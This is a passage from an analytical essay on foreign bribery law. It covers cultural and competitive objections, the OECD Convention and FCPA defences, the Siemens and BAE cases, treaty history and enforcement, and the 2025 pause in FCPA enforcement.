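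Salbu pressed this objection in a series of articles in the late 1990s. Spahn quotes him as urging the United States to use persuasion and to avoid "trying to force cultural monism throughout the world". He accepted that every country had laws against its own officials taking bribes. But on her account he thought that unwritten local customs should take priority over the written laws of both countries, out of respect for cultural differences. (He was no friend of corruption. His 2001 article calls bribery a serious problem and treats the institution as plainly wrong.)

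Spahn's best reply comes from the American statute, which allows a payment if the written law of the official's country permits it. A government that regards such payments as legitimate can therefore make them lawful for American companies by writing them into its law, perhaps as a tax, a commission or a licence fee. Spahn says no government has done this, which she takes as a sign that approval of bribes is less common outside the United States than Salbu suggests.

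Written law is imperfect evidence of what people think. Governments sometimes pass laws to please lenders and then ignore them, and Spahn herself describes one regional treaty as adopted "on paper, at least". But poorer countries have helped create rules against bribery as well as tolerating an American one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* identifies the Inter-American Convention of March 1996 as the first international treaty against corruption, ahead of the OECD's. Spahn credits Latin American reformers with leading that effort. By June 2020, 187 countries had joined the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which requires its parties to criminalise both domestic and foreign bribery.

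She also reports two conversations. An elderly rice farmer in Bali, blind from cataracts that he knew surgery could cure, told her that less corruption would help his family more than anything else. A student at Peking University, a committed Communist, told her to work on corruption if she wanted to help Chinese people. Two conversations prove little about two very large countries, but they do show that Salbu's appeal to local custom leaves open whose custom it is, since an official and a farmer in the same village may see the payment differently.

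Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee's theory of business ethics can explain why common practice is not enough to justify bribery. They let communities set many of their own business standards, but only within limits they call hypernorms, principles basic enough to bind every community. In their view, bribery violates the hypernorm of "necessary social efficiency", roughly the duty to use a society's shared resources well. Salbu quotes them on the "paradox of corruption", their term for bribery being both disapproved of and prevalent everywhere. If they are right, widespread bribery in a country is weak evidence that people there approve of it.

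A political version of the objection holds that rich countries impose the ban for their own benefit. Spahn answers that the United States gave up business by acting alone, which does not fit that motive. The size of the loss is uncertain, but her point holds as long as the country did not gain. She is less convincing when she criticizes Salbu for quoting Senator Jesse Helms, who wanted to "push" European allies into banning foreign bribery. She accuses Salbu of picking an unrepresentative voice from the 1970s debates over the FCPA, but in the passage she reproduces, he says that Helms was talking about the OECD Convention, two decades later.

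David Kennedy of Harvard Law School offers a different criticism, which Spahn takes more seriously. He sees the campaign against corruption mainly as an ideological tool that helps to sell privatisation, deregulation and free trade. He thinks it works because nearly everybody condemns corruption and so hesitates to question whatever comes with it. This may be a fair warning about reformers, but it doesn't help Salbu, because it requires nearly everybody to condemn corruption, and Salbu's custom argument depends on that being false.

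Spahn notes that some people in poorer countries also regard payments from foreign companies as reparation or tribute. This argument is less persuasive because the money usually goes to individual officials, not the public. She also cites work by Yasheng Huang of MIT on local Chinese firms that cannot pay as much as multinationals. Those firms face an uneven field of their own, and it gets worse when one foreign company matches another's bribes.

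### How the treaty treats necessity

The governments that negotiated the OECD Convention attached an official explanation to it, the *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997). Under Commentary 7, a bribe is an offence regardless of its size, its results, perceptions of local custom, the tolerance of local authorities or "the alleged necessity of the payment in order to obtain or retain ...". This rules out both the cultural and the competitive argument, so a firm that could prove it had no chance of winning without a bribe would still be guilty.

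Commentary 4 extends the offence to a company that was the best-qualified bidder or could properly have received the business anyway. This rules out the defence that Griffiths and Crisp offer for firms that pay to release a contract they have fairly won. The law is stricter here than some moral accounts of bribery. Drake, following Carson, separates bribes from grease payments, which encourage an official to do his job. A company that pays a minister to sign a contract it deserves could say it is only paying him to do his job.

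Part of the answer is in Commentary 3. It allows a country to define the offence as inducing a breach of duty, but only on the understanding that every public official has a duty to exercise judgement impartially. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the official's own country imposes that duty. An official who signs only for bidders who pay him is not being impartial, even if he signs for the best one.

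Commentary 1 to the Convention notes that the official has often induced or pressured the payer. The Convention avoids the term "active bribery", which lawyers in some countries use for the payer's offence, because it might suggest that the payer took the initiative and the official was a passive victim. Even so, the drafters did not make pressure from the official a defence.

The drafters did allow two exceptions. A payment is lawful if the written law of the official's country, including case law, permits or requires it. Small facilitation payments, made to get officials to perform functions such as issuing licences, also fall outside the offence. The drafters called these payments corrosive and noted that they are generally illegal where they occur, but thought it impractical for other countries to criminalise them.

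Someone could accept Green's moral test and agree that the ruined partnership did nothing wrong, yet still want the law to offer it no defence. A legislature can reject a defence because companies would abuse it, even if a few honest firms would deserve it. A court would also struggle to test a claim that everyone else was bribing, since the witnesses who could confirm it would be confessing to crimes.

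### The defences in the American statute

The FCPA is similar. It has one exception and two affirmative defences, which are defences that the accused must prove:

- **Facilitating payments.** The exception covers payments to speed up routine governmental action, such as processing a visa or connecting a telephone line. A decision to award business does not count as routine.
- **Local law.** The accused can show that the written laws and regulations of the official's country made the payment lawful.
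- **Genuine business expenses.** The accused can show that the payment was a reasonable expense, such as an official's travel or lodging, directly related to demonstrating a product or carrying out a contract.

None of these depends on what competitors were paying, so proving that every other bidder offered a bribe would not give a manager a defence.

The Act also makes little allowance for defensive bribes. It covers payments to retain business as well as payments to obtain it, so it applies to a firm that pays only to keep what it already has. The Justice Department's guide describes a 2010 case in which a freight company and six of its customers in the oil and gas industry resolved charges of bribing customs officials in more than ten countries. Many of the payments allowed existing business to continue. The seven companies paid more than $235 million.

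In *United States v. Kay* (2004), a federal appeals court held that bribes to reduce customs duties and sales taxes can also count as payments to obtain or retain business. It reasoned that a company with lower taxes has more money to use against its competitors. Under this reading, the law protects honest competitors as well as the foreign public. A competitor that also bribes might have no right to complain about the payment, but the offence doesn't depend on whether anyone complains.

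### A threat to blow up an oil rig

The FCPA applies only to payments made "corruptly", which the Justice Department's guide explains as an intent or desire to wrongfully influence the recipient. In its 1977 report on the bill, quoted by FCPAméricas, the Senate committee said that paying an official to keep an oil rig from being dynamited would not have the necessary corrupt purpose. The guide makes the same exception for extortion but does not extend it to "mere economic coercion".

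A federal court in New York applied this distinction in *United States v. Kozeny* (2008). Viktor Kozeny, a Czech-born financier, had led a group of investors who hoped to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatised it. Prosecutors alleged that he had bribed senior Azerbaijani officials to secure the sale on favourable terms. Frederic Bourke, an American businessman who had invested in the venture, faced trial for conspiring to violate the FCPA. His lawyers wanted to argue that the payments were lawful in Azerbaijan, where the criminal code released people from liability if they had paid under extortion. They also wanted to argue to the jury that, because of the extortion, he lacked the corrupt intent that the Act requires.

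Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected the argument from local law. She held that the local-law defence requires a lawful payment, and that a rule excusing the payer does not make the payment lawful. Her reasoning also weakens Salbu's position, because it means that a country does not permit some bribes just by choosing not to punish them.

She accepted that a victim of extortion who paid under a genuine threat of injury or destruction might not have acted corruptly. But she separated such threats from a demand for money as the price of entering a market or getting a contract. An investor can walk away from that demand, unlike the owner of an oil rig threatened with destruction. A jury convicted Bourke in 2009, but American prosecutors never managed to extradite Kozeny from the Bahamas.

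By this standard, competitive pressure is almost never extortion. A firm that loses a bid because its rival bribed is where it was before the competition, without a contract it had no right to. The minister who threatened to exclude Griffiths's firm from government work put heavy pressure on it, but a firm that paid him would probably have had no defence. The small partnership that passes Green's moral test would probably have none either, because the partners can walk away, even though doing so would ruin them.

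The line between bribery and extortion is harder to draw for companies that have already invested. If an official threatens to seize a working factory, the owner would be paying to keep property it can't move, rather than to enter the market. FCPAméricas treats a threat of improper expropriation as extortion, but the guide's sentence refers to demands made under an imminent threat of physical harm. Courts have had few opportunities to settle the matter, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2022) notes how few reported cases address the meaning of "corrupt".

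It was commenting on a formal opinion the Justice Department had issued that January, when a company asked whether it could pay to free a ship's captain detained by a foreign navy. The department said it would not prosecute, because the obvious purpose of the payment was to protect an employee from imminent harm, so it was not corrupt. The company also had no business in the country and wanted none, so it would not be paying to obtain or retain business. Salbu's food donor could probably make the same argument if it had no commercial interests in the country at war. A firm that paid to beat a rival could not, because it would be paying to win business.

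Demands for money remain common, and Yockey notes in *Solicitation, Extortion, and the FCPA* that many firms report them whether or not they have compliance programmes. The law does not stop these demands, but it requires firms to refuse nearly all of them, and knowing this in advance may help a manager who has to explain a refusal to an official.

### What Siemens's managers thought they had to do

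Siemens, the German engineering company, is the largest test of the claim that a firm has to bribe. It kept paying bribes after Germany made foreign bribery a crime in 1999, and after listing its shares in New York in March 2001, which brought it under the FCPA. In its complaint, the SEC counted at least 4,283 payments to government officials between March 2001 and September 2007, worth about $1.4 billion. The payments helped Siemens sell power plants in Israel, metro trains in China and identity cards in Argentina, among other things.

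Reinhard Siekaczek, who had managed a bribery budget of tens of millions of dollars a year in Siemens's telecommunications division, told reporters in 2008 that he and his colleagues had known the payments were unlawful. He said they paid to keep the business unit alive and save thousands of jobs. Lockheed's chairman had made much the same argument in 1975, and Siekaczek may well have believed it. A Munich court gave him a two-year suspended sentence and a fine.

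In December 2008 Siemens settled with the American and German authorities. Its fines and repaid profits came to more than $1.6 billion, including what it had paid in Germany the year before. The American criminal fine was $450 million, although the recommended minimum under the federal sentencing guidelines was $1.35 billion. Prosecutors reduced the fine because of the company's cooperation and reforms, and gave it no credit for the supposed need to compete.

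Because Siemens settled, no court ruled on whether necessity could excuse the bribes. The parent company pleaded guilty to offences involving its accounts and internal controls, which helped it remain eligible for public contracts. Only its subsidiaries in Bangladesh and Venezuela admitted conspiring to bribe. Penalties on this scale also may not deter a firm that simply weighs costs against benefits. According to the SEC, Siemens made over $1.1 billion in profit on the transactions in its complaint. If managers had put the chance of being caught at one in ten, the expected penalty would have been about $160 million.

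Siemens survived after it stopped paying bribes. It replaced most of its top management and greatly enlarged its compliance staff. Its revenue was about €77 billion in the financial year that ended just before the settlement and about €76 billion two years later, despite a worldwide recession in between. This counts against the prediction that the company would be ruined, at least for the group as a whole. But Siemens is an enormous firm with many products customers want, and nobody knows how much it would have sold if it had kept bribing. Group revenue also doesn't show what happened to the business unit Siekaczek was worried about.

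### The BAE inquiry and the Saudi threat

The Convention also requires governments to resist the argument from competition. Article 5 leaves prosecutors their usual discretion, but investigations and prosecutions must not be influenced by national economic interest, the possible effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved. According to Commentary 27, this is meant to protect prosecutors from improper political influence. Without such a rule, a government could ban foreign bribery and then drop every case in which a conviction might lead an exporter to lose orders.

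A British case tested the rule. According to the High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research* (2008), a team from the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and corruption, began investigating BAE Systems in July 2004. The team was looking into alleged bribery in the Al-Yamamah contracts, under which BAE supplied military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. In late 2005 the company urged the authorities to stop, arguing that the inquiry would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and endanger the next stage of the aircraft business. The investigators cited Article 5 and continued.

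A year later investigators were about to look at Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives then threatened to cancel a planned purchase of Typhoon fighters and to end cooperation with Britain on intelligence. British newspapers reported that the Saudis might buy French aircraft instead, so in this case too a competitor might have won the sale. The British ambassador told the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, that lives were at risk if the Saudis stopped sharing information about terrorism. On 14 December 2006 Wardle ended the investigation. He said he had given no weight to commercial or economic interests.

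Two campaigning groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, asked the courts to overturn his decision. They won in the High Court in April 2008. According to The Times's law report of *Regina (Corner House Research and Another) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008), the director could end such an inquiry only on his own independent judgement, not in response to a threat by a foreign power. The judges worried, as Green had about individual bribes, that giving in would encourage more threats.

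The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed this in July. The judges held that Wardle had acted within his discretion when he decided that protecting British lives outweighed the public interest in pursuing the bribery case (New Law Journal, *Law Reports*, 2008). The appeal also raised the question of whether the court should interpret Article 5 at all (Thomas, 2008). The court did not have to, because Wardle had said that he would have made the same decision even if it breached the Convention.

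The judges therefore never decided whether Article 5 allows a prosecutor to consider national security when the danger comes from a quarrel with another state. That is a serious gap, because Saudi Arabia's threat to withhold intelligence was also a threat to relations between the two countries, one of the considerations Article 5 rules out. A customer with enough leverage can turn a commercial dispute into a security problem, and few customers for bribed contracts have as much leverage as a government that buys fighter aircraft and shares intelligence about terrorists.

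Even so, the outcome did not support the argument from competition. BAE's appeal to lost orders failed in 2005, and the director officially disregarded it in 2006. He relied on a threat to people's lives, which puts his decision closer to the oil rig example than to the price of a contract. A sceptic would say that the fighter sale mattered more to the government than anyone admitted, and the sale did go ahead. The New Law Journal's *Decision right, message wrong* (2008) reported that lawyers thought the case had further damaged Britain's reputation for fighting corruption. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, agreed with the result but called the situation "extremely distasteful".

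The Saudi threat had less effect on American prosecutors, who had opened their own inquiry. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to make false statements, including some about its compliance with the FCPA, but did not admit to bribery. It paid a $400 million fine.

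## The case for binding rivals to the same rule

A firm that refuses to bribe while its rivals pay has a legitimate grievance, though this does not entitle it to bribe too. Supporters of a common rule say governments should make the rivals' bribes a crime as well. Unlike repealing the ban on the firm's own bribes, this would also spare the public contracts awarded through bribery.

Pieth explains the thinking behind the OECD Convention in similar terms. If every major exporter refuses to pay bribes, an official who demands one will struggle to find anyone who will pay. Pieth adds that this works only if governments apply the rule evenly to everyone who might pay. The United States took twenty years to get its main competitors to adopt the rule, and many of them still rarely enforce it.

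### Complaints and failed negotiations, 1975 to 1988

In 1975, before it passed the FCPA, the Senate voted unanimously to ask for anti-bribery rules in trade negotiations. Several senators later argued that passing the law would show leadership and give American diplomats more leverage. Brewster reports that some thought other countries might copy it, but none did.

Diplomats sought an international rule against bribery through several organisations. At the United Nations, they negotiated over a treaty against "illicit payments" until 1979, when the talks collapsed amid Cold War politics and disputes between rich and poor countries. One dispute was over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. The OECD adopted a general principle against bribery in 1976 but did not follow it up. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner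 of the World Trade Organization (WTO), did not regard corruption as a trade issue. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, called on companies to regulate themselves, but little changed.

American companies complained that they were losing business, and some pressed for repeal while others pressed for a treaty. Brewster argues that the government eased the tension by hardly enforcing the law. Prosecutors and the SEC brought only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million.

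Congress gave both camps something in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. The act narrowed the FCPA by adding the defences for local law and genuine business expenses, and by requiring prosecutors to show that a company knew about a bribe paid by its agent or had deliberately avoided finding out. In return, the president had to seek an agreement with America's main competitors. Legislators named the OECD as the forum, which made sense because its members were the countries whose firms the Americans were complaining about.

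### From tax-deductible bribes to a treaty

The United States put its request to the OECD in 1989. According to Pieth, the other governments distrusted the project, and both they and the Americans sent fairly junior officials. The working group spent its first years comparing national laws. Most members still let companies deduct foreign bribes. At a tax rate of 50 percent, deducting a $2 million bribe saved a firm $1 million in tax, so taxpayers at home covered half of the bribe. Brewster notes that embassy staff from some countries even helped companies work out which officials to pay.

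Pieth thinks President George H. W. Bush's administration would probably have accepted a refusal from competitors such as Japan, if only because that would have been a reason to weaken or abolish the FCPA. The Clinton administration pushed much harder from 1993. Its Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, had helped draft the FCPA under Carter. Around the same time, large penalties against General Electric and Lockheed persuaded American companies that the law was there to stay.

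The OECD's members then moved in stages:

- In 1994 they adopted a recommendation to take effective measures against foreign bribery. It was not binding and mostly listed subjects for each country to examine, but the members also agreed to review one another's progress.
- In April 1996 they recommended an end to the tax deduction. Germany abolished its own in 1999.
- In May 1997 they agreed to submit criminal laws to their parliaments by April 1998 and to open treaty negotiations at once.

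France and Germany demanded the treaty. The Americans and the working group had expected to rely on recommendations, which they thought would be quicker. Germany wanted to negotiate at the United Nations and France at the WTO, and earlier attempts suggested that either route could take years. The compromise kept the talks at the OECD and set a deadline of the end of 1997, and ministers signed the Convention on 17 December of that year.

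The drafters also had to deal with the fear of going first. Under Article 15 of the OECD Convention, the treaty would take effect 60 days after ratification by five of the ten largest exporters, provided that those five accounted for at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports. These were the first five to ratify:

| Country | Ratified in 1998 | Share of the ten's exports | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
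| Japan | 13 October | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Germany | 10 November | 17.5% | 32.1% |
| United States | 8 December | 19.7% | 51.8% |
| United Kingdom | 14 December | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Canada | 17 December | 6.3% | 66.4% |

The Convention therefore took effect on 15 February 1999. Any group of five needed both the United States and Germany to reach 60 percent, so neither country risked being bound under this rule while the other stayed out. A fallback clause would have let willing countries go ahead from 1999 if the threshold had not been met. Article 15 gave governments a version of the assurance Hobbes had asked for, but only about ratification. Britain, for example, ratified in 1998 but had no specific law in force until February 2002.

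### What "equivalence" requires

The Convention's preamble calls equivalence among the parties' measures "an essential object and purpose" of the treaty. Countries must ratify without exemptions that would undermine that equivalence, so a government could not join but exempt its arms makers. The official commentaries use the term "functional equivalence", meaning laws may differ in form as long as they have the same effect.

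In practice this gave governments considerable freedom. They could write a separate statute, as the United States had, or add foreign officials to their existing bribery laws. Japan put the offence in its law on unfair competition. Countries whose legal systems do not hold companies criminally liable could use civil or administrative penalties instead, if these were "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A country could confiscate the profits from a bribe or impose a fine with a similar effect.

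The penalty a rival actually expects matters more to a competing firm than the wording of the rival's law. Suppose firm B's country copies the law that binds firm A, but its prosecutors bring so few cases that B's expected penalty is only $500,000. If A refuses to pay, B earns $7.5 million by bribing and only $5 million by refusing, so B still bribes and A loses the contract, as it did before the treaty.

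The Convention does little to close this gap. Brewster, in *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, points out that the treaty is clear about what laws a country must pass but vague about how hard it must work to enforce them. She contrasts this with trade agreements, where anyone can look up a tariff and see whether a government has kept its promise. When a country has no bribery cases, its exporters may be honest or its prosecutors may not be looking. This makes it hard for other governments to show that the country has broken the treaty, and therefore to justify retaliating.

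### How the peer reviews work

The parties rely instead on reviewing each other. They do this through the OECD Working Group on Bribery, which Pieth chaired for many years. The reviews have come in phases:

- **Phase 1** examined the text of each country's law. Reviewers found serious faults in about a third of the countries, and those that amended their laws then went through a second check.
- **Phase 2** looked at whether the authorities were able to apply the law. Examiners from other member countries visited and questioned up to 100 people, including prosecutors, company managers and campaigners. The full round took almost seven years.
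- **Phase 3**, which began in 2010, concentrated on enforcement.
- **Phase 4** continues this work, and reviewers now check what countries have done about earlier recommendations.

In Phases 2 and 3, the examined country answered a questionnaire and hosted a visit by the examiners. The examiners then presented a draft report to the whole group, which debated it and agreed on recommendations. The country could defend itself and publish a dissent, but it could not block the report alone. It had to report back orally after one year and in writing after two.

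Pieth thinks countries with similar failings are unlikely to treat each other leniently, partly because the members are commercial rivals and none wants to give a competitor special treatment. That is plausible where one country's laxity takes business from another country's firms. It is less convincing when both governments protect their exporters, since each has something to lose from a strict standard.

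If a country does not improve, the group can send letters to its ministers, order another visit or issue a public warning. It used most of these methods against Britain after the Serious Fraud Office dropped the BAE investigation. The group demanded entirely new legislation, made Britain report twice a year and, in October 2008, said it might consider trade sanctions. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. Pieth believes the pressure was necessary, though he is judging a group he led. Even on his account, the group obtained a better statute, which is easier to demand of a government than more prosecutions.

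### Did the American law cause the treaty?

The United States had already banned foreign bribery on its own, so the negotiations did not fit the prisoner's dilemma that scholars often use to describe them, in which every country gains from a common ban but would rather leave the sacrifice to others. That model fits countries that have not yet acted. In the two-bidder example, a treaty costs firm B $3 million. B's government therefore has a commercial reason to sign only if it believes A's country will otherwise repeal its law, which would cost B even more.

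By the mid-1990s repeal looked unlikely, so commercial interest alone does not explain why America's competitors signed. Brewster suggests other reasons in her later article on the FCPA. In the 1960s some prominent scholars had argued that bribes could help an economy by getting around rigid bureaucracies. By the 1990s economists had growing evidence of the damage bribes did, and in 1996 the World Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, publicly called corruption a cancer. The French, German and British governments had at first resisted the treaty on economic grounds, but bribery scandals at home also made it awkward for their politicians to defend bribes abroad.

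Business opinion also shifted towards the treaty. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group that former World Bank officials helped to found, drafted a letter supporting it for the heads of large companies to sign. The International Chamber of Commerce, of which General Electric was a leading member, also lobbied governments. Pieth thinks the end of the Cold War mattered too, because Western governments no longer needed to tolerate corrupt allies to limit Soviet influence.

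Brewster nevertheless concludes that the treaty would almost certainly not exist without the FCPA. American firms that could not escape the law had a reason to want it applied to everyone, and their complaints kept the issue on the government's agenda through fifteen years of failure. When opinion elsewhere changed, negotiations were already under way at the OECD.

This explains well why there was an OECD treaty aimed at companies that pay bribes, but something similar might have happened anyway. The Inter-American Convention came first, and the European Union agreed a convention on corruption within its borders in May 1997. The Senate had also asked for international rules two years before the FCPA existed. It seems clear that the FCPA did not set the example some senators had expected. If it worked at all, it did so by giving American exporters a grievance, which repeal would have resolved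 faster than a treaty. If Congress had repealed the law, as some firms wanted, General Electric and its allies would have had much less reason to lobby foreign governments.

The treaty in turn changed how the United States enforced its own law. Between 1997 and 2016 the authorities brought 428 FCPA cases, more than ten times as many as in the previous two decades, and seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies. Brewster argues that prosecutors could now pursue American firms without favouring their competitors, because they could pursue the competitors too. They had long been able to prosecute foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, and in 1998 Congress extended their authority to foreigners who furthered a bribe while on American territory. The treaty also committed other governments to help with evidence. Another cause was an American law passed in 2002,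 after the Enron scandal, that gave investigators new powers.

### Whether American prosecutions led other countries to enforce

American prosecutors can hold a foreign rival to the same rule by charging it. Some writers think the prosecutors also shame or frighten the rival's home government into enforcing its own law. Germany and Britain, for example, completed their first cases only after American authorities began investigating Daimler and BAE.

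In a 2011 study using data from 1998 to 2008, the political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman estimated that an American prosecution of a foreign company raised the odds of a first foreign bribery case in the company's home country more than twentyfold. They suggested that a prosecution alerts other firms to the risk, helps local investigators get money and support, and may give opposition parties an issue to campaign on.

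Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, repeated the analysis with official OECD data on 29 countries up to 2018. They found a similar but much weaker pattern for first cases, with the odds rising about 4.5 times. They then looked at later cases, because a government that has changed its policy should keep prosecuting. Hungary completed more than two dozen actions, but all of them came from one investigation into a telephone company, whereas Finland had only a handful of cases but completed a new one in most years between 2009 and 2016. Acorn and Allen therefore counted the years in which a country concluded a new case. By that measure, American prosecutions had no statistically detectable effect after a country's first case.

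Finally, they accounted for how much each country exports to highly corrupt countries. Germany and Britain trade heavily with such countries, so their companies have more opportunities to bribe and are more likely to attract prosecutors from any country. After this adjustment, the American prosecutions had no clear effect even on first cases. Exports to corrupt markets did have a clear effect. When they grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of enforcement rose by a factor of about 1.7. The OECD's reviews had no clear effect in the same model.

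The re-examination is good reason to reject the twentyfold estimate, but it does not show that the effect is zero. Only 18 countries in the data had a first case. With exposure included, Acorn and Allen's estimate for first cases is an increase of about 1.6 times, and the usual margin of error runs from roughly a halving of the odds to more than a fourfold increase. That range easily includes a moderate effect. The study also cannot show whether foreign companies bribe less because they fear American prosecutors. If they do, American prosecutors may be binding rivals quite effectively without help from the rivals' own governments.

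### Agreements among the firms themselves

Firms can also try to bind each other without waiting for governments. Pieth recommends such collective action to companies that face demands for bribes, since the law gives them almost no excuse for paying. The firms need some way to check on each other, or on the official, because a promise alone leaves the incentive to cheat. In the earlier example, a bidder gains an extra $3 million by bribing while its rival stays honest.

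Integrity pacts, which Transparency International developed in the 1990s, bind rivals to the same rule for a single public contract. The government body awarding the contract and every bidder sign a promise not to ask for, offer or pay bribes. An independent monitor, often from a local civic group, reads the tender documents, attends meetings and follows the work after the award. A company that breaks the pact can lose the contract, forfeit a deposit and be excluded from later tenders. Because every bidder signs, none has to assume that the others are free to pay bribes.

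How well this works depends on the monitor. A monitor who attends meetings and reads documents can spot a specification written to suit one bidder, but not a payment into a foreign bank account. The results are also hard to measure. Supporters cite contracts that came in well below the official estimate, but the estimate may have been too high, and authorities that accept a monitor are probably already more honest than average.

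The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network, which shipping companies set up in 2011, deals with extortion by port officials, who often demand cash or cigarettes from a ship's captain and threaten to delay the ship if he refuses. Member companies report these demands anonymously, and the network uses the reports to identify the worst ports and press their governments for reform. In Argentina, for example, inspectors could declare a ship's hold too dirty to carry grain unless the captain paid. The government changed the inspection rules in 2017 after working with the network, which has since reported a steep fall in such demands.

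That figure comes from the members' own reports, so it could also fall if captains stopped reporting, and the reports are not proof that members refuse to pay. Shipping companies also have an easier task than rival bidders. A captain who pays an inspector avoids a delay but does not take a contract from another shipping line, so every company gains if the demands stop and none gains much by secretly encouraging them. The network's success is weak evidence that firms could police bribes for contracts in the same way.

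### Where the rule still does not bind

The 46 parties to the Convention are the 38 OECD members and eight other countries. Ukraine joined the Working Group in December 2025 and is acceding to the Convention. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026), these 47 countries account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90 percent of foreign direct investment.

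Far fewer countries enforce the Convention than have joined it. By Brewster's count, only thirteen parties had convicted anyone of foreign bribery by the end of 2012, and three others had each brought one case that ended in an acquittal. Acorn and Allen found that eight of the original signatories, including Mexico, Ireland and Portugal, had not completed any cases about twenty years after the Convention took effect. Germany has been among the more active countries, convicting 69 people and six companies between 2005 and 2010. Britain and Switzerland have also brought cases regularly.

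A raw count of cases could make a country look active because of one scandal with many defendants. The OECD's enforcement data, which now run to the end of 2025, help avoid this by separating foreign bribery from related offences such as false accounting, and cases against individuals from cases against companies. Acorn and Allen's results also suggest that a lack of cases is less alarming in a country like Iceland, whose firms do little business in corrupt markets, than in a large exporter of aircraft or construction services.

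Spain shows how slowly a government can respond even when its peers tell it exactly what to change. The Working Group gave Spain 70 recommendations in 2022. By the 2025 follow-up report, Spain had fully carried out 15, partly carried out 21 and not addressed the other 34, according to the National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

The largest gap is that China, the world's biggest exporter of goods, has never joined the Convention, and neither has India. China made foreign bribery a crime under its own law in 2011, but other governments do not review its enforcement as they do Spain's. A European or American firm bidding against a Chinese one can therefore still make the complaint that Lockheed's chairman made in 1975. The Convention does cover bribes to officials anywhere in the world, so when two firms from member countries compete for a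 contract in China or India, the ban applies to both.

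## The case for relaxing the rule while rivals bribe

China and India have not joined the OECD Convention, so a government that waits for every rival to accept the same rule may wait a long time. Some people conclude that it should relax the rule for its own companies in the meantime. President Trump took this position on 10 February 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14209, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (Federal Register, 2025). He told reporters that the FCPA "sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster", according to IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*.

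### Competitors, ports and minerals

The White House stated the complaint about rivals most directly in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement*. It argued that the law harms American companies by barring them from "practices common among international competitors, creating an uneven playing field".

On this view, companies that obey the ban lose contracts to competitors who bribe, and they also spend money on lawyers and internal investigations. The host country is no less corrupt as a result, because its officials take bribes from somebody else. This last claim is the replacement argument, which appears explicitly in neither the order nor the fact sheet. Supporters need it only if they care about the host country as well as American interests. If American refusals made officials there more honest, relaxing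 the rule would hurt the people those officials serve.

Trump also argued that the country's security depends partly on whether American firms win "strategic business advantages" abroad, such as in critical minerals and deep-water ports. If they lose a port, a rival state may control it for decades, whereas the loss of an aircraft order costs shareholders and workers money.

In the example of the two bidders, suppose the contract is for a port, and A's country gains an extra $20 million in security if A wins. When the law binds only A, B always wins and A's country gets none of this. If A may also bribe, it has an even chance of winning, which is worth $10 million to its country on average. That is more than the $4 million the firm gains from being allowed to bribe. But a treaty that stopped both firms from bribing would also give A an even chance. The security benefit therefore makes unequal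 rules more urgent to fix, but it doesn't favour either remedy. Relaxing the rule has the advantage that Washington can do it without Beijing's consent.

Apart from its argument about rivals, the order also describes enforcement as having become "overexpansive and unpredictable". Mike Koehler, who wrote the history of the Act's origins, defended a pause on similar grounds in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mike Koehler on Trump's Pause on FCPA Enforcement*. He objected that enforcement had changed without any change in the law, and that three to five officials had controlled it for fifteen to twenty years. He also asked how much money they made after leaving government. If he is right, the government had a good reason to review its practice, whether or not foreign companies paid bribes.

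As evidence, the White House cited the 26 FCPA actions that the Justice Department and the SEC filed in 2024, and their average of 36 a year over the previous decade. At least 31 companies were under investigation at the end of 2024. These figures count enforcement actions and investigations, so they don't measure how much business American companies had lost.

### What the order did

For 180 days, Attorney General Pam Bondi was not to open any new FCPA investigations or prosecutions unless she made an individual exception. She also had to review every existing case, write new guidelines and decide whether past cases called for "remedial measures". Any later case would need her specific authorisation.

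The Act stayed in force because only Congress can repeal it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges over a bribe, so a manager who paid one during the pause could still face trial under the next president.

A government could also relax its rule as a bargaining move, promising to restore it once its rivals adopt the same one. This may be the best case for relaxing it. In the example, B's government has no commercial reason to sign a treaty while the law binds only A. Once A bribes too, B earns only $4 million, and a common ban would raise that to $5 million. But Trump's order made no such offer. It tied the return of enforcement to an American review of guidelines, not to what China or any other country did about bribery.

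### The guidelines of June 2025

Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, ended the pause two months early, on 9 June 2025, when he issued the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). He told prosecutors to consider, among other things:

- whether the bribery has links to a drug cartel or another transnational criminal organisation, for example through a shared money launderer;
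- whether it "deprived specific and identifiable U.S. entities of fair access to compete", or caused economic injury to identifiable Americans;
- whether it threatens national security, especially in defence, intelligence or key infrastructure;
- whether it is serious, with substantial payments, elaborate concealment or obstruction of justice;
- whether a foreign authority is willing and able to prosecute the same conduct.

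Prosecutors must also focus on individuals, work quickly, and consider how an investigation may affect a company's employees and lawful business. Only the head of the department's Criminal Division, or someone more senior, can approve a new case. According to Koehler, FCPA cases had long needed approval from headquarters, so this requirement raised the level at which approval must be given.

Trump had complained that prosecutors punished Americans for "routine business practices in other nations". Blanche read the phrase narrowly, reminding prosecutors of the statute's existing exceptions and telling them not to focus on low-value courtesies that are generally accepted in business. These instructions don't protect a company that pays a minister $2 million because its competitor offered the same.

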